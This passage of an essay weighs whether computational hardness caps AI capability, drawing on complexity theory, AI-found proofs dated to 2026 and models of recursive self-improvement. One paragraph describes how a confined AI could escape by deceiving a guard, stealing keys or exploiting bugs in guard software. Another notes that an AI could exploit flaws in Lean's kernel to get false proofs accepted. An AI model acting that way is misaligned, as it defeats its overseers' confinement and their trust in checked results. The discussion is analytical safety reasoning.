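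The machines still make bad mistakes. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo by creating positions in which KataGo misjudged large groups of stones that form a ring. An amateur learned the method and beat KataGo without a computer's help. So a heuristic can be far above the human level on the positions that normally arise but below it on others.

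### Do small advantages stay small?

According to step 3, the best solver can manage only slightly larger problems than its rivals. Branwen answers that complexity theory leaves out constant factors by design. Better code and specialised chips can make one solver thousands of times faster than another, and a powerful AI might also get hold of many more computers.

That answer is good when the work grows like n² but weak when it grows like 2ⁿ. A better algorithm matters more, because it can lower the constant that is raised to the power n. With 10¹⁸ steps, a solver that takes 2ⁿ steps can reach n = 59, one that takes 1.1ⁿ can reach 434, and one that takes 1.01ⁿ can reach 4,165. For 3-SAT, researchers had lowered the constant from 2 to about 1.31 before OpenAI found a method that, for large enough n, takes fewer steps than cⁿ for any constant c above 1. Step 3 therefore holds only if the rivals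 have roughly equally good algorithms, and a more intelligent machine might well have better ones.

As for step 4, small advantages can bring large rewards in a contest. Branwen compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of 2,882 with the 3,358 of Komodo, a leading program in 2016. The rating formula predicts that Komodo would score 94 per cent against him. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match 99.8 per cent of the time. (The formula counts a draw as half a win, so the second figure is only illustrative.)

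Advantages can also accumulate, contrary to step 5. An investor who earns 8 per cent a year ends up with 59 per cent more after 50 years than one who earns 7 per cent. But steps 4 and 5 are reasonable for some activities that are not contests. A charity that plans its own deliveries, for example, gains very little from making a nearly perfect route 0.04 per cent shorter.

Branwen's best evidence against step 4 comes from animals. A cat has about 760 million neurons, 11 times as many as a mouse, but does not seem 11 times as capable. Humans have about 86 billion. Each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, but humans still reached the moon, so diminishing returns don't imply small consequences.

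A similar argument for claim 2 starts from limits on prediction, such as chaos. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) replies that the existence of such limits doesn't show that people are close to them. In a large forecasting contest run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the best participants predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away. They also beat professional analysts who had access to secret information. If some people can predict that much better than typical experts, it would be surprising if no machine could predict better than people. Sotala also cites Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein's view that long-range political forecasts are close to impossible, so there may be little room for improvement on some questions.

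To overtake people, a machine therefore needs only heuristics that are better than ours, even if still imperfect, as Aaronson put it. He added that even a proof of P = NP wouldn't guarantee that machines would overtake us, though it might speed things up.

Step 7 does not account for copying. A champion Go player takes many years to train, and the skill is lost when the player dies, but anyone with the hardware can run a thousand copies of a trained program right away. Even machines no cleverer than people could change a great deal if there were billions of them.

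### When a good approximation is hard too

Much of the case against claim 2 relies on good-enough answers, but for some problems even those are infeasible to guarantee. Nautilus' *One-Way Salesman Finds Fast Path Home* reports that computer scientists have long known a fast method for the travelling salesman problem that finds a route at most 1.5 times as long as the best. That guarantee relies on ordinary distances, where going from A to B through C is never shorter than going directly. If trips can have arbitrary lengths, and P ≠ NP, no fast method can guarantee even a route at most a million times as long as the best.

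The PCP ("probabilistically checkable proof") theorem, proved in the early 1990s, is the main tool for showing such limits. Take a version of 3-SAT with 8,000 conditions, each of which involves three different switches and fails for one of their eight possible settings. Setting every switch by coin toss will satisfy seven-eighths of the conditions on average, or 7,000. The question is whether a clever method can guarantee noticeably more when some setting of the switches satisfies all 8,000.

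At first this looks quite possible. Translating an impossible Sudoku into 3-SAT in the usual way may give a list in which all the conditions but one can hold, so satisfying 99 per cent of them reveals nothing about the puzzle. The PCP theorem widens the gap. In a stronger form, which Johan Håstad proved in 1997, it works like this:

1. Start with any list of conditions, such as the translation of a Sudoku.
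2. Convert it, in polynomial time, into a longer list. If some setting satisfies everything in the old list, some setting satisfies everything in the new one.
3. If not, every setting of the new list satisfies at most a tiny bit more than seven-eighths of the conditions.
4. Run the clever method on the new list. If it satisfies more than that, the Sudoku has a solution. If it doesn't, the Sudoku has none.

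A fast method that always did noticeably better than coin-tossing on these lists would also give a fast way to solve every problem in NP, so no such method exists if P ≠ NP.

The theorem's name comes from another use of the same gap. A person who claims to have solved the Sudoku can write down a setting for the new list as proof. A checker can then test the claim without reading the whole proof, by picking conditions at random and looking at three switches for each. If the Sudoku has no solution, about one condition in eight must fail, so 50 random checks miss the error only about once in 800 times.

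Other problems have different limits. Fast methods can solve the knapsack problem to any accuracy short of perfection. At the other extreme, if P ≠ NP, no fast method is guaranteed to find even 1 per cent of the largest group of Facebook users who are all friends with one another. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports another result of this kind from this summer, on the closest vector problem, which is to find the point of a regular grid, in many dimensions, that lies nearest to a given target. OpenAI proved that the problem remains hard even if the chosen point may be farther from the target than the nearest one by a factor that grows like some power of the number of dimensions.

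### The Unique Games Conjecture

For many problems, there was a gap between what the best method could guarantee and what anyone had proved impossible. In 2002 the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed a conjecture that would close many of these gaps at once.

A unique game is like a room full of clocks with a long list of rules such as "clock B is three hours ahead of clock A". It is called unique because setting one clock fixes the time on every clock that shares a rule with it. If all the rules can hold together, it is easy to find the right times by setting one clock and following the rules around the room. But if someone has altered 1 per cent of the rules, following them soon leads to contradictions, and nothing marks the false ones.

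Khot conjectured that, if the dials have enough hours, it is NP-hard to distinguish a list of rules in which 99 per cent can hold at once from one in which at most 1 per cent can. Many experts doubted it. Quanta Magazine's *First Big Steps Toward Proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) reports that nobody had produced a specific hard example.

People also doubted Khot's conjecture because it had a surprising consequence. Prasad Raghavendra had shown that, if the conjecture was true, a single technique called semidefinite programming gives the best possible guarantee for a huge family of problems. The technique replaces each yes-or-no choice with an arrow in a space of many dimensions, finds the best arrangement of arrows, and turns the arrows back into choices. The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz told Quanta Magazine that belief in the conjecture came to depend on whether people thought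 the technique was that powerful, and many did not.

OpenAI's AI proved the unique games conjecture in October 2026. Aaronson's post *The Mathocalypse* describes the proof, which comes with a version for the proof checker Lean. The conjecture implies that many important problems have no good polynomial-time approximation if P ≠ NP, as Discopal's *Unique games conjecture* explains.

One example is splitting party guests between two rooms so that as many feuding pairs as possible are apart. Tossing a coin for each guest separates half the feuding pairs on average. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson used semidefinite programming to guarantee about 87.8 per cent of the maximum possible number. Håstad's work ruled out guarantees above about 94 per cent, which left room for improvement. Now that Khot's conjecture is a theorem, no polynomial-time method can guarantee 88 per cent if P ≠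 NP.

This is the closest thing to a theorem in favour of claim 2. People reached the limit in 1995, and a superintelligence could not offer the host a better guarantee. But the limit applies only to guarantees that hold for every possible party. For the travelling salesman, the guarantee is a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest, yet on real maps people find routes within a small fraction of 1 per cent of the shortest. To show that AI would stay close to the human level, someone would have to show that the problems it meets are as hard as the worst ones.

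### Are typical problems hard?

In 1995 the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds we might live in, which differ in how hard typical problems are. He illustrated them with a teacher who wants to embarrass the young mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss by setting a problem that Gauss can't solve. She must be able to show the class a solution.

| World | What is true there | What the teacher can do |
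|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something almost as useful | Nothing, since Gauss can solve whatever she can check |
| Heuristica | Hard cases exist, but finding one takes about as long as solving it | Almost nothing, since Gauss can solve nearly every problem she finds |
| Pessiland | Some problems are hard in typical cases, but one-way functions don't exist | Stump Gauss, but without knowing the answer herself |
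| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but strangers can't agree on a secret in public | Stump Gauss and then show the answer |
| Cryptomania | Strangers can agree on a secret in public | Share a secret with the class while Gauss listens |

Nobody knows which world we live in. Internet security depends on strangers' computers agreeing on secret keys, so people who use it are relying on our world being Cryptomania. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture doesn't settle the question, because the conjecture concerns worst cases. OpenAI's faster algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't settle it either, because it still takes more than polynomial time.

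If we live in Heuristica, the theorems about hardness have almost no bearing on what an AI could do in practice, and step 1 of Branwen's argument fails. In the last three worlds, some typical problems are hard for every mind. But even Cryptomania requires only that people can generate hard problems. A cipher's designer tries to remove every regularity that an attacker might use. No one has removed the regularities from proteins, delivery routes or aircraft design, so hard ciphers are weak evidence that such tasks are hard.

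Which of the worlds we live in matters more for Adams's proposal to confine AIs with hard problems. In Minicrypt or Cryptomania, an AI without the key to an encrypted file can't feasibly read it by calculation, however intelligent it is, but it might still get the key from someone's desk. Branwen describes how the National Security Agency got around strong ciphers by planting hardware in computers sent through the post, tapping cables and stealing keys. An AI that could deceive a guard, or find an error in the guard's software, wouldn't need a new algorithm for factoring. Hard problems can protect encrypted data well, but confinement also depends on the people, hardware and software around the AI being secure.

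### Are people already universal?

The physicist David Deutsch argues for something like claim 2 on different grounds. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be understood. If so, a machine could think faster and hold more in working memory, but it could never have an idea that people are inherently unable to grasp. He concludes that "in every important sense, humans and AIs will never be other than equal".

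In the comments on the blog post *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*, Häggström (2022) replied that by the same reasoning he couldn't lose at chess to Magnus Carlsen, since both of them are universal explainers. His correspondent objected that Deutsch had never claimed robots couldn't defeat humanity. The objection is fair, but Deutsch did write "in every important sense", and whether one side can defeat the other is surely important.

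Universality is a claim about what a mind could do with unlimited time and memory. A person with enough paper could carry out any program by hand, including a language model. At one operation a second, they would need more than 600 million years to do the 2 × 10¹⁶ operations required for an hour's conversation with the model. Branwen imagines an ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years to study human civilisation. He says that even if the ant succeeded, the understanding would be in the notebooks.

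Deutsch could answer that carrying out a program's steps isn't the same as understanding, and that a person who understood a machine's idea wouldn't need to repeat all its calculations. A short proof may be easy to understand even though it took an enormous search to find. So people may still be able to learn from machines, but that doesn't make them as able as machines to find such proofs. Some results may have no explanation short enough for a person to take in during a lifetime.

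The writer Elliot Temple, whom the correspondent quoted, estimated that a computer a thousand times as powerful as a brain would be very roughly as good as a thousand people. That estimate depends on whether the work can be divided. In 1999, world champion Garry Kasparov won a chess game against more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by vote. A mind that ran a thousand times faster would have nearly three years to think for every day its opponent had, and could use each conclusion in the next step of its reasoning. Deutsch allows for machines with that kind of speed and with more memory. Since speed and memory determine which computations are feasible, his argument is compatible with machines being much more capable than humans.

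## What do AI's proofs of open problems show about the limits?

Mathematics is the clearest test of how far computational difficulty holds AI back in practice. A program can check a formal proof step by step, whereas judging a book takes a reader, so the main obstacle in mathematics is finding the proof.

### Gödel's letter to von Neumann

In the 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert hoped for a mechanical procedure that would decide whether any mathematical statement is true. Gödel, Church and Turing proved in the 1930s that no such procedure exists. In a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, Gödel pointed out that a smaller question was still open, namely how quickly a machine can decide whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. Aaronson recounts that the letter became famous among computer scientists after its rediscovery in the 1980s.

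Gödel's question is computable. If each symbol is a bit, there are 2ⁿ strings of n symbols, and a machine can check whether each one is a valid proof. But exhaustive search soon becomes impossible as n grows. There are about 10³⁰¹ strings of 1,000 bits, which is only about 125 characters. Lloyd's universe-sized computer, testing one string per operation since the big bang, could have checked every string of up to 398 bits, or about 50 characters.

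Gödel asked whether a faster method could search for a proof of length n in only Kn or Kn² steps, for some constant K. He wrote that this would have "consequences of the greatest magnitude", because machines could then do all of a mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms. If a machine found no proof for a very large n, the mathematician would have no reason to think further about the problem.

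If the number of steps may grow as any fixed power of n, Gödel's question becomes P versus NP, because deciding whether a short proof exists is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a program can check a proposed proof in polynomial time. It is NP-hard because a machine that could solve it quickly could also quickly tell whether a Sudoku grid of any size has a solution, which is itself an NP-hard problem. If the grid has a solution, the statement "this grid has a valid completion" has a fairly short proof, which consists of the completed grid and a check of every row, column and box. If the grid has no solution, the statement is false, and a sound formal system has no proof of it.

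Codebreaking can be turned into a mathematical problem in a similar way. "Some 128-bit key turns this page of English into that AES ciphertext" is a mathematical statement. Its proof is just the key and some arithmetic, so a computer could check it in well under a second, but nobody knows a feasible way to find the proof without being given the key.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results, each of which solves an open problem or makes progress on one. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The 372 families equal about 9 per cent of that number, but this is not exactly a success rate, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times'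 *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results came from one fixed procedure and took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. OpenAI has not said how long the failures took. If they also took three hours each, the total was about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours per family of results.

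OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that the company did not publish the prompts or the computing time for each problem. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland said people should treat the single-prompt claim as unverified until others can try the model. His objection affects estimates of how much effort the proofs took, not whether they are correct.

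The costs of other results vary widely. OpenAI said in August that the tokens needed to solve ten open problems cost about $2,000 in total. But its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, used a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars of computing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

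Many of the 722 papers came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier proved results. OpenAI warned that some of the results without a Lean proof could contain errors and promised to fix them quickly, according to Free Press Journal. Aaronson (2026) noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that by 20 November, nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean proof, though several without one had been wrong.

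### New proofs about computation itself

Some of this autumn's theorems are about the limits of computation. VP ≠ VNP concerns two formulas that look almost the same. Take a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row. Its determinant is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. For a larger table, both formulas pick one number from each row without using any column twice, multiply the numbers, and add up the products for every possible choice. The only difference is that the determinant puts a minus sign in front of half the products. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* points out that a 13 by 13 table already has more than six billion products.

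The minus signs make the determinant much easier to compute. Subtracting a multiple of one row from another leaves the determinant unchanged, so a computer can turn most of the table into zeros and finish in about n³ steps. This doesn't work for the permanent, for which the best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that no method using only additions and multiplications could compute the permanent in polynomially many steps.

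Anthropic's proof shows that any such method needs at least about n raised to the power c(log n)^(1/3), where c is some positive constant. OpenAI's bound is slightly lower. The bound eventually exceeds every fixed power of n because the exponent grows without limit, but the exponent grows very slowly. If c is 1, the exponent is 1.9 when n is 1,000, and it doesn't reach 10 until n is about 10⁴³⁴. With the same c, the bound for a 1,000 by 1,000 table is about 500,000 steps, fewer than the million numbers in the table. So the theorem settles Valiant's question, but it doesn't show that any permanent of practical interest is infeasible to compute.

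Theorists had reason to expect such proofs to be hard to find. In the 1990s Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich proved that, if good pseudorandom generators exist, a large class of methods can't prove that P ≠ NP. A proof by any of these methods would also give a way to distinguish the generators' output from real randomness. Aaronson explains that Anthropic's and OpenAI's proofs should avoid this barrier because they end with diagonalisation, an old technique that constructs something different from every item on a list. Turing used it to prove that no program can always tell whether another program will stop.

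The next day, 24 November, OpenAI proved a limit on how fast two n by n tables of numbers can be multiplied. The school method takes about n³ steps, and in October the company had found a method that takes about n²·²⁵. The proof shows that no method using only arithmetic operations can have a smaller exponent. Gasarch writes in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he had been prepared for a better method, or for a long period without one, but had never considered that someone might prove 2.25 optimal. Aaronson says in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he had never expected such a proof to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

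AI is also finding faster algorithms. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method for finding the network with the lowest total weight that connects a set of points. It makes no random choices and runs in time proportional to the size of the input, a combination researchers had sought for decades. The three say that AI generated the main ideas, which they then checked and simplified.

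### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about how regularly the prime numbers occur. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime, where ln x is the natural logarithm of x. Adding up 1/ln x for the whole numbers from 2 to n therefore estimates how many primes there are up to n. The hypothesis implies that the error in this estimate never grows much faster than √n. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion, and the estimate is too high by only about 38,000, while √n is a million. But such examples can't prove the hypothesis, however many are checked, because the pattern might fail for larger n.

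On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude in about six weeks. He steered the search towards certain ideas, and Claude proposed and developed arguments. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that he started in a simpler mathematical setting and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (Techno-Science, 2026) reports that he says Claude far surpassed him in the final stages.

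The proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Even at ten characters a line, that is about 1.4 billion bits, so an exhaustive search would have had about 2 to the power of 1.4 billion candidates. The groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof the next day. They checked that the files ran, that the proof used no extra assumptions, and that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis. People have to do this last check, because Lean can't verify that a formal statement means what its author intended.

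Confirming the proof was much easier than understanding it. Alpöge says he doesn't yet understand all of the arguments, and his attempt to write a readable version passed 250,000 pages (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

### Many attempts and one checker

A reliable checker makes it possible to use a model that is usually wrong. If each attempt has a probability p of success, and the attempts are independent, then the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

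1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a model proves a certain theorem in 1 per cent of attempts. The probability that a hundred attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one proof is 63 per cent. With 500 attempts, it is 99.3 per cent. Lean rejects the failed attempts, so the user sees only the proof that works.

| Chance of success per attempt | After 100 attempts | After 500 attempts | After 10,000 attempts |
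|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99.3% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | 99.995% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 0.05% | 1% |

Typing random bits is also repeated sampling, but each attempt has only about a 1 in 10³⁰¹ chance of producing a particular 1,000-bit proof. Training raises the chance enough for repetition to help.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Large Language Monkeys* by giving a language model a set of real software bugs, with test programs to check the repairs. The model fixed 15.9 per cent of the bugs with one attempt at each, and 56 per cent with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43 per cent with a single attempt.

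An average success rate doesn't show whether repeated attempts will help, however. If a model always proves one theorem in a hundred and never proves the others, its average is also 1 per cent, but repeated attempts prove nothing new. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found that on any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially as attempts increase. Across a whole set of problems, the failure rate falls much more slowly, because a few very hard problems account for most of the remaining failures.

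A checker helps even more if it can approve parts of a proof. Suppose a proof needs ten steps, and the model gets each one right a tenth of the time. It would write the whole proof correctly about once in ten billion attempts. If Lean can check each step separately, the model needs about ten attempts per step, or a hundred altogether. This is Ashby's method of selecting an answer piece by piece. It requires a good plan, though, because the ten steps must together prove the theorem.

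By 2026 researchers were using this combination on open problems. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes an agent in which language models propose proof strategies and Lean checks the steps. The agent solved nine previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Even a single run can contain many attempts, since a model that spots a mistake in its reasoning can try another approach.

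### When nobody can check reliably

Without a reliable checker, more attempts produce more wrong answers along with the right ones. Suppose a reviewer accepts every correct proof but also accepts 5 per cent of the incorrect ones. If the model succeeds 1 per cent of the time, the reviewer will accept about 5 correct proofs and 25 incorrect ones from 500 attempts. Ten times as many attempts give ten times as many of each, so an accepted proof still has only about a one in six chance of being correct. If the model succeeds once in a million attempts, the reviewer will accept about 50,000 incorrect proofs for every correct one.

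Taking the most common answer doesn't necessarily help either. If 1 per cent of attempts give the right number and 5 per cent give the same wrong one, more attempts only make it more likely that the wrong number will be the most common. Brown and colleagues tested a small model on a set of school mathematics problems. With 10,000 attempts at each problem, it produced at least one right answer to 98 per cent of them. But their best method for choosing an answer without a checker was right only about 41 per cent of the time, hardly better than with 100 attempts.

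Research proofs in ordinary prose are harder to check than proofs in Lean, but easier to check than most work outside mathematics. OpenAI tried ten research problems in February, and *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) noted that it was hard to establish whether the proofs were correct without expert review. Most work outside mathematics has no equivalent of Lean. A company can't try 500 strategies for the same year and keep the best, and patients can't safely test 500 drugs suggested by a model.

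Aaronson mentions past bugs in Lean's kernel that allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and he thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining flaws to prove something false. Repeated attempts increase the risk, because a search that keeps every proof the checker accepts will also keep any false proof it accepts by mistake. Several independently written programs checked the Riemann proof, which helps because a false proof would have had to pass all of them.

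### Which forecasts were wrong?

These proofs show that worst-case hardness doesn't imply practical limits on AI. Finding short proofs is NP-complete, yet AI has found proofs that people had sought for decades, or for 167 years in Riemann's case. Myhrvold's argument that hard problems would leave people with work that computers can't do fails in mathematics, the field where it seemed most likely to hold.

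Aaronson's 2011 suggestion also looks much weaker now. He thought people might have an advantage over computers in work like proving Fermat's Last Theorem and designing faster algorithms. AI has since designed many faster algorithms. NDTV reports that Claude also wrote a computer-checked version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, largely on its own, though Andrew Wiles had discovered the proof in the 1990s.

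The proofs are also evidence against claim 2, because they show that it was possible to do better than human mathematicians had. The mathematician Jonathan Keating looked at the weaker result about Riemann's zeta function that OpenAI published in October. He found many familiar ideas that people hadn't had the courage, foresight or "mental capacity to put together", as he says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*. If he is right, part of the machine's advantage came from combining known ideas on a scale that people can't manage, which doesn't require a fast algorithm for NP-hard problems.

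### Is proof search easy after all?

AI's proofs of open problems don't show that finding proofs is easy in general. Mathematicians choose problems connected to things they already understand, so their problems have a lot of structure. AES is designed so that statements about its keys have no such structure. A method that could quickly find every short proof would break ciphers like AES, and none of the published proofs provides such a method.

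October's algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't provide one either. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), Anthropic published its own refutation of the exponential time hypothesis a few hours after OpenAI's and wrote that the result has no implications for solving such problems in practice. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture even extends the list of problems that are hard to approximate if P ≠ NP.

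Some theorems are out of reach whether or not P equals NP, because their shortest proofs are too long. This follows from the work of Church and Turing:

1. Suppose some formula, computable from the length of a statement, gave an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof, if it had one.
2. A machine could then try every string up to that limit and find out whether the statement has a proof.
3. But Church and Turing proved that no machine can do this for every statement.
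4. So no such formula exists, and some short theorems have proofs longer than 2ⁿ symbols, or any other computable function of their length n.

No mind, however clever, could write out such a proof. But a different set of axioms might allow a much shorter one, and nobody knows whether any theorem mathematicians want to prove is of this kind.

### What does an unsolved problem show?

About nine-tenths of OpenAI's 4,000 problems had no published result in October, but these problems don't mark the limit of what AI can do. In August an Anthropic employee asked Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it improved a known result about how many of the zeta function's zeros obey the hypothesis (Anthropic, *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*, 2026). Alpöge and Claude had a full proof just over three months later. The evening before Alpöge announced it,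 someone asked Aaronson whether an AI would need several more years to prove the hypothesis, and he replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more.

Something similar happened with a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made in 2009. The conjecture implies that quantum computers can't have a certain kind of advantage over ordinary ones. Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, says he was surprised that OpenAI's October release didn't include it. He assumed the company had tried it and wondered whether it was much harder than the rest. A month later, a startup called Physical Superintelligence announced a proof it had found with an internal Claude model.

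When one of today's AI models fails to prove a statement, the failure shows only that it didn't find a proof. The attempt may have been unlucky, the model may lack an idea that the next one will have, or the proof may be too long for anyone. The statement may also be false, or impossible to prove or disprove from the usual axioms. Gödel's machine would remove much of this uncertainty, because it would either output a proof of at most n symbols or establish that none exists. If it took Kn² steps, checking for a proof of up to 1.4 billion bits would take about 2K × 10¹⁸ steps, which is feasible unless K is very large.

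## Does computational difficulty prevent rapid self-improvement?

In 1965 I. J. Good suggested that a machine much cleverer than any person could design better machines, which could design even better ones. He expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

The eight-step argument about hard problems concerns how much a machine would gain from being cleverer. Self-improvement raises the separate question of whether machines get better at design work faster than the work gets harder.

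### Naam's square law

Naam thought computational difficulty would prevent an intelligence explosion. In a passage quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, he supposes that designing a mind of level N takes N² units of work, and that an AI is twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it. If a mind of level 2 does two units of work, it can design a mind of only level 1.41, since N² = 2. Its successor would be about 70 per cent as intelligent as it is, so there would be no explosion.

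This can't be right as it stands because, as Branwen points out, the AI could copy itself and get an equally intelligent successor with almost no work. The arithmetic also leaves out time. Under Naam's own law, building a mind of level 2 takes 2² = 4 units of work, so a level 1 team that does one unit a year needs four years. In the next four years the AI, working twice as fast, does eight units, which is enough to build a successor of level √8, or about 2.83. That successor is 1.41 times as intelligent as its designer, rather than 0.71 times.

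Progress still slows down. The next mind reaches level 3.36 and the one after 3.67, and the levels approach 4 without ever passing it. Naam reached a similar conclusion in his second post, using a spreadsheet made by a reader, Paul Baumbart. Almost any difficulty that grew more than proportionally with intelligence made the curve level off.

To show how much of this comes from the square law, the table keeps that law and changes the other assumptions.

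| Generation (four years each) | Each design starts from scratch | Each design builds on earlier work | From scratch, but hardware doubles every generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.83 | 3.46 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.36 | 5.09 | 8 |
| 4 | 3.67 | 6.80 | 16 |
| 5 | 3.83 | 8.57 | 32 |

If designers keep what earlier designers learned, the level is the square root of all the work done so far, and it rises by nearly two every generation without a ceiling. If the hardware doubles every generation, the level doubles too. The ceiling at 4 depends on keeping the hardware fixed and throwing away the old design, and companies developing AI do neither. Naam acknowledged that his curves left out the new hardware the rest of the world would keep producing.

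Branwen objects most strongly to the model's assumption of fixed hardware. If each doubling of intelligence needs more computation than the last, the obvious response is to get more computation, and he thinks it could increase by thousands or millions of times. Under the square law, a millionfold increase in hardware would raise the ceiling on intelligence a millionfold. Under an exponential law, where a mind of level N takes eᴺ units of work, it would raise the ceiling only from about 3.1 to about 19. Branwen's reply is therefore much stronger against the square law, Naam's modest guess, than against the exponential law, Naam's pessimistic one.

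He also argues that improvement compounds as long as the returns stay positive, because a more capable mind can acquire more of the resources it needs. Neither Good nor the novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, required intelligence to rise forever. Their arguments only require it to reach a level well above ours.

The spreadsheet defined intelligence as the ability to do AI research, so a mind of level 4 does this research four times as fast as the original team. Nobody knows what else it could do. It might be slightly better than people at medicine and politics, or far better, and we can't tell which from a ceiling of 4.

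### NP-hard problems in chip design

An older argument for slow self-improvement is that an AI would have to solve computationally hard problems to improve itself. For example, a compiler has to fit a program's values into a processor's small number of fast storage places, called registers. Two values can share a register only if the program never needs both at once. Deciding whether 16 registers are enough is like deciding whether a network of points can be coloured with 16 colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour, which is NP-hard. Laying out the wires on a chip leads to problems related to the travelling salesman problem. If P ≠ NP, no designer has a fast method that always finds the best answer to such problems.

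Engineers have never needed to find the best possible design. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and some recent chips have more than 100 billion. Searching every possible design would have become impractical very early in that history. Designers kept the work feasible by using heuristics and by building chips from blocks they could test separately.

The argument does show that some things have little room for improvement. The record tour of the world, for example, can hardly get any shorter. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) mentions that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found algorithmic improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1 per cent. Much larger gains came from changing the task the computer performs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026)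 reports that the computation required to train a model as good as GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

### Returns to software research

Economists who study self-improvement now use figures like that one instead of a scale of intelligence. They define software efficiency as the inverse of the computation needed to reach a given ability, so efficiency doubles when engineers can train an equally good model with half the computation.

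The return to software research, r, is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If AIs do all the research and the number of chips is fixed, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers.

Take r = 2, and suppose people and machines have done 100 units of research so far.

1. Efficiency doubles when the total reaches 141, since doubling the total would double efficiency twice. Suppose those 41 units take a year.
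2. There are now twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling takes another 59 units, to reach 200, and they finish in eight and a half months.
3. With four times as many researchers as at the start, the next 83 units take six months.

With r = ½, total research effort has to quadruple for efficiency to double. If the first doubling takes 300 units of effort and one year, the next takes 1,200 units, which would take twice as many researchers two years.

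| Doubling of efficiency | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 1 year |
| 2nd | 8.5 months | 12 months | 2 years |
| 3rd | 6 months | 12 months | 4 years |
| 4th | 4.2 months | 12 months | 8 years |
| 5th | 3 months | 12 months | 16 years |

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. If r stayed at 2 forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. That can't happen, because even the best program has to do some computation, so r must eventually fall.

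If designers build on earlier work, Naam's square law gives r = ½, because doubling the level takes four times as much research. A cube law would give r = ⅓. His objection is therefore a guess that r is below 1, and researchers can try to estimate r from data.

An acceleration may also be short. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a program that already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its maximum speed, so no rewriting could make it more than twice as fast. Similarly, if training has two parts that each take half the computation, and AI helps with only one, training will still take at least half as much computation as before. They expect such "growth spurts" because AI will probably help most with the parts of the work where checking whether a change is an improvement takes few resources.

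### Is the return above 1?

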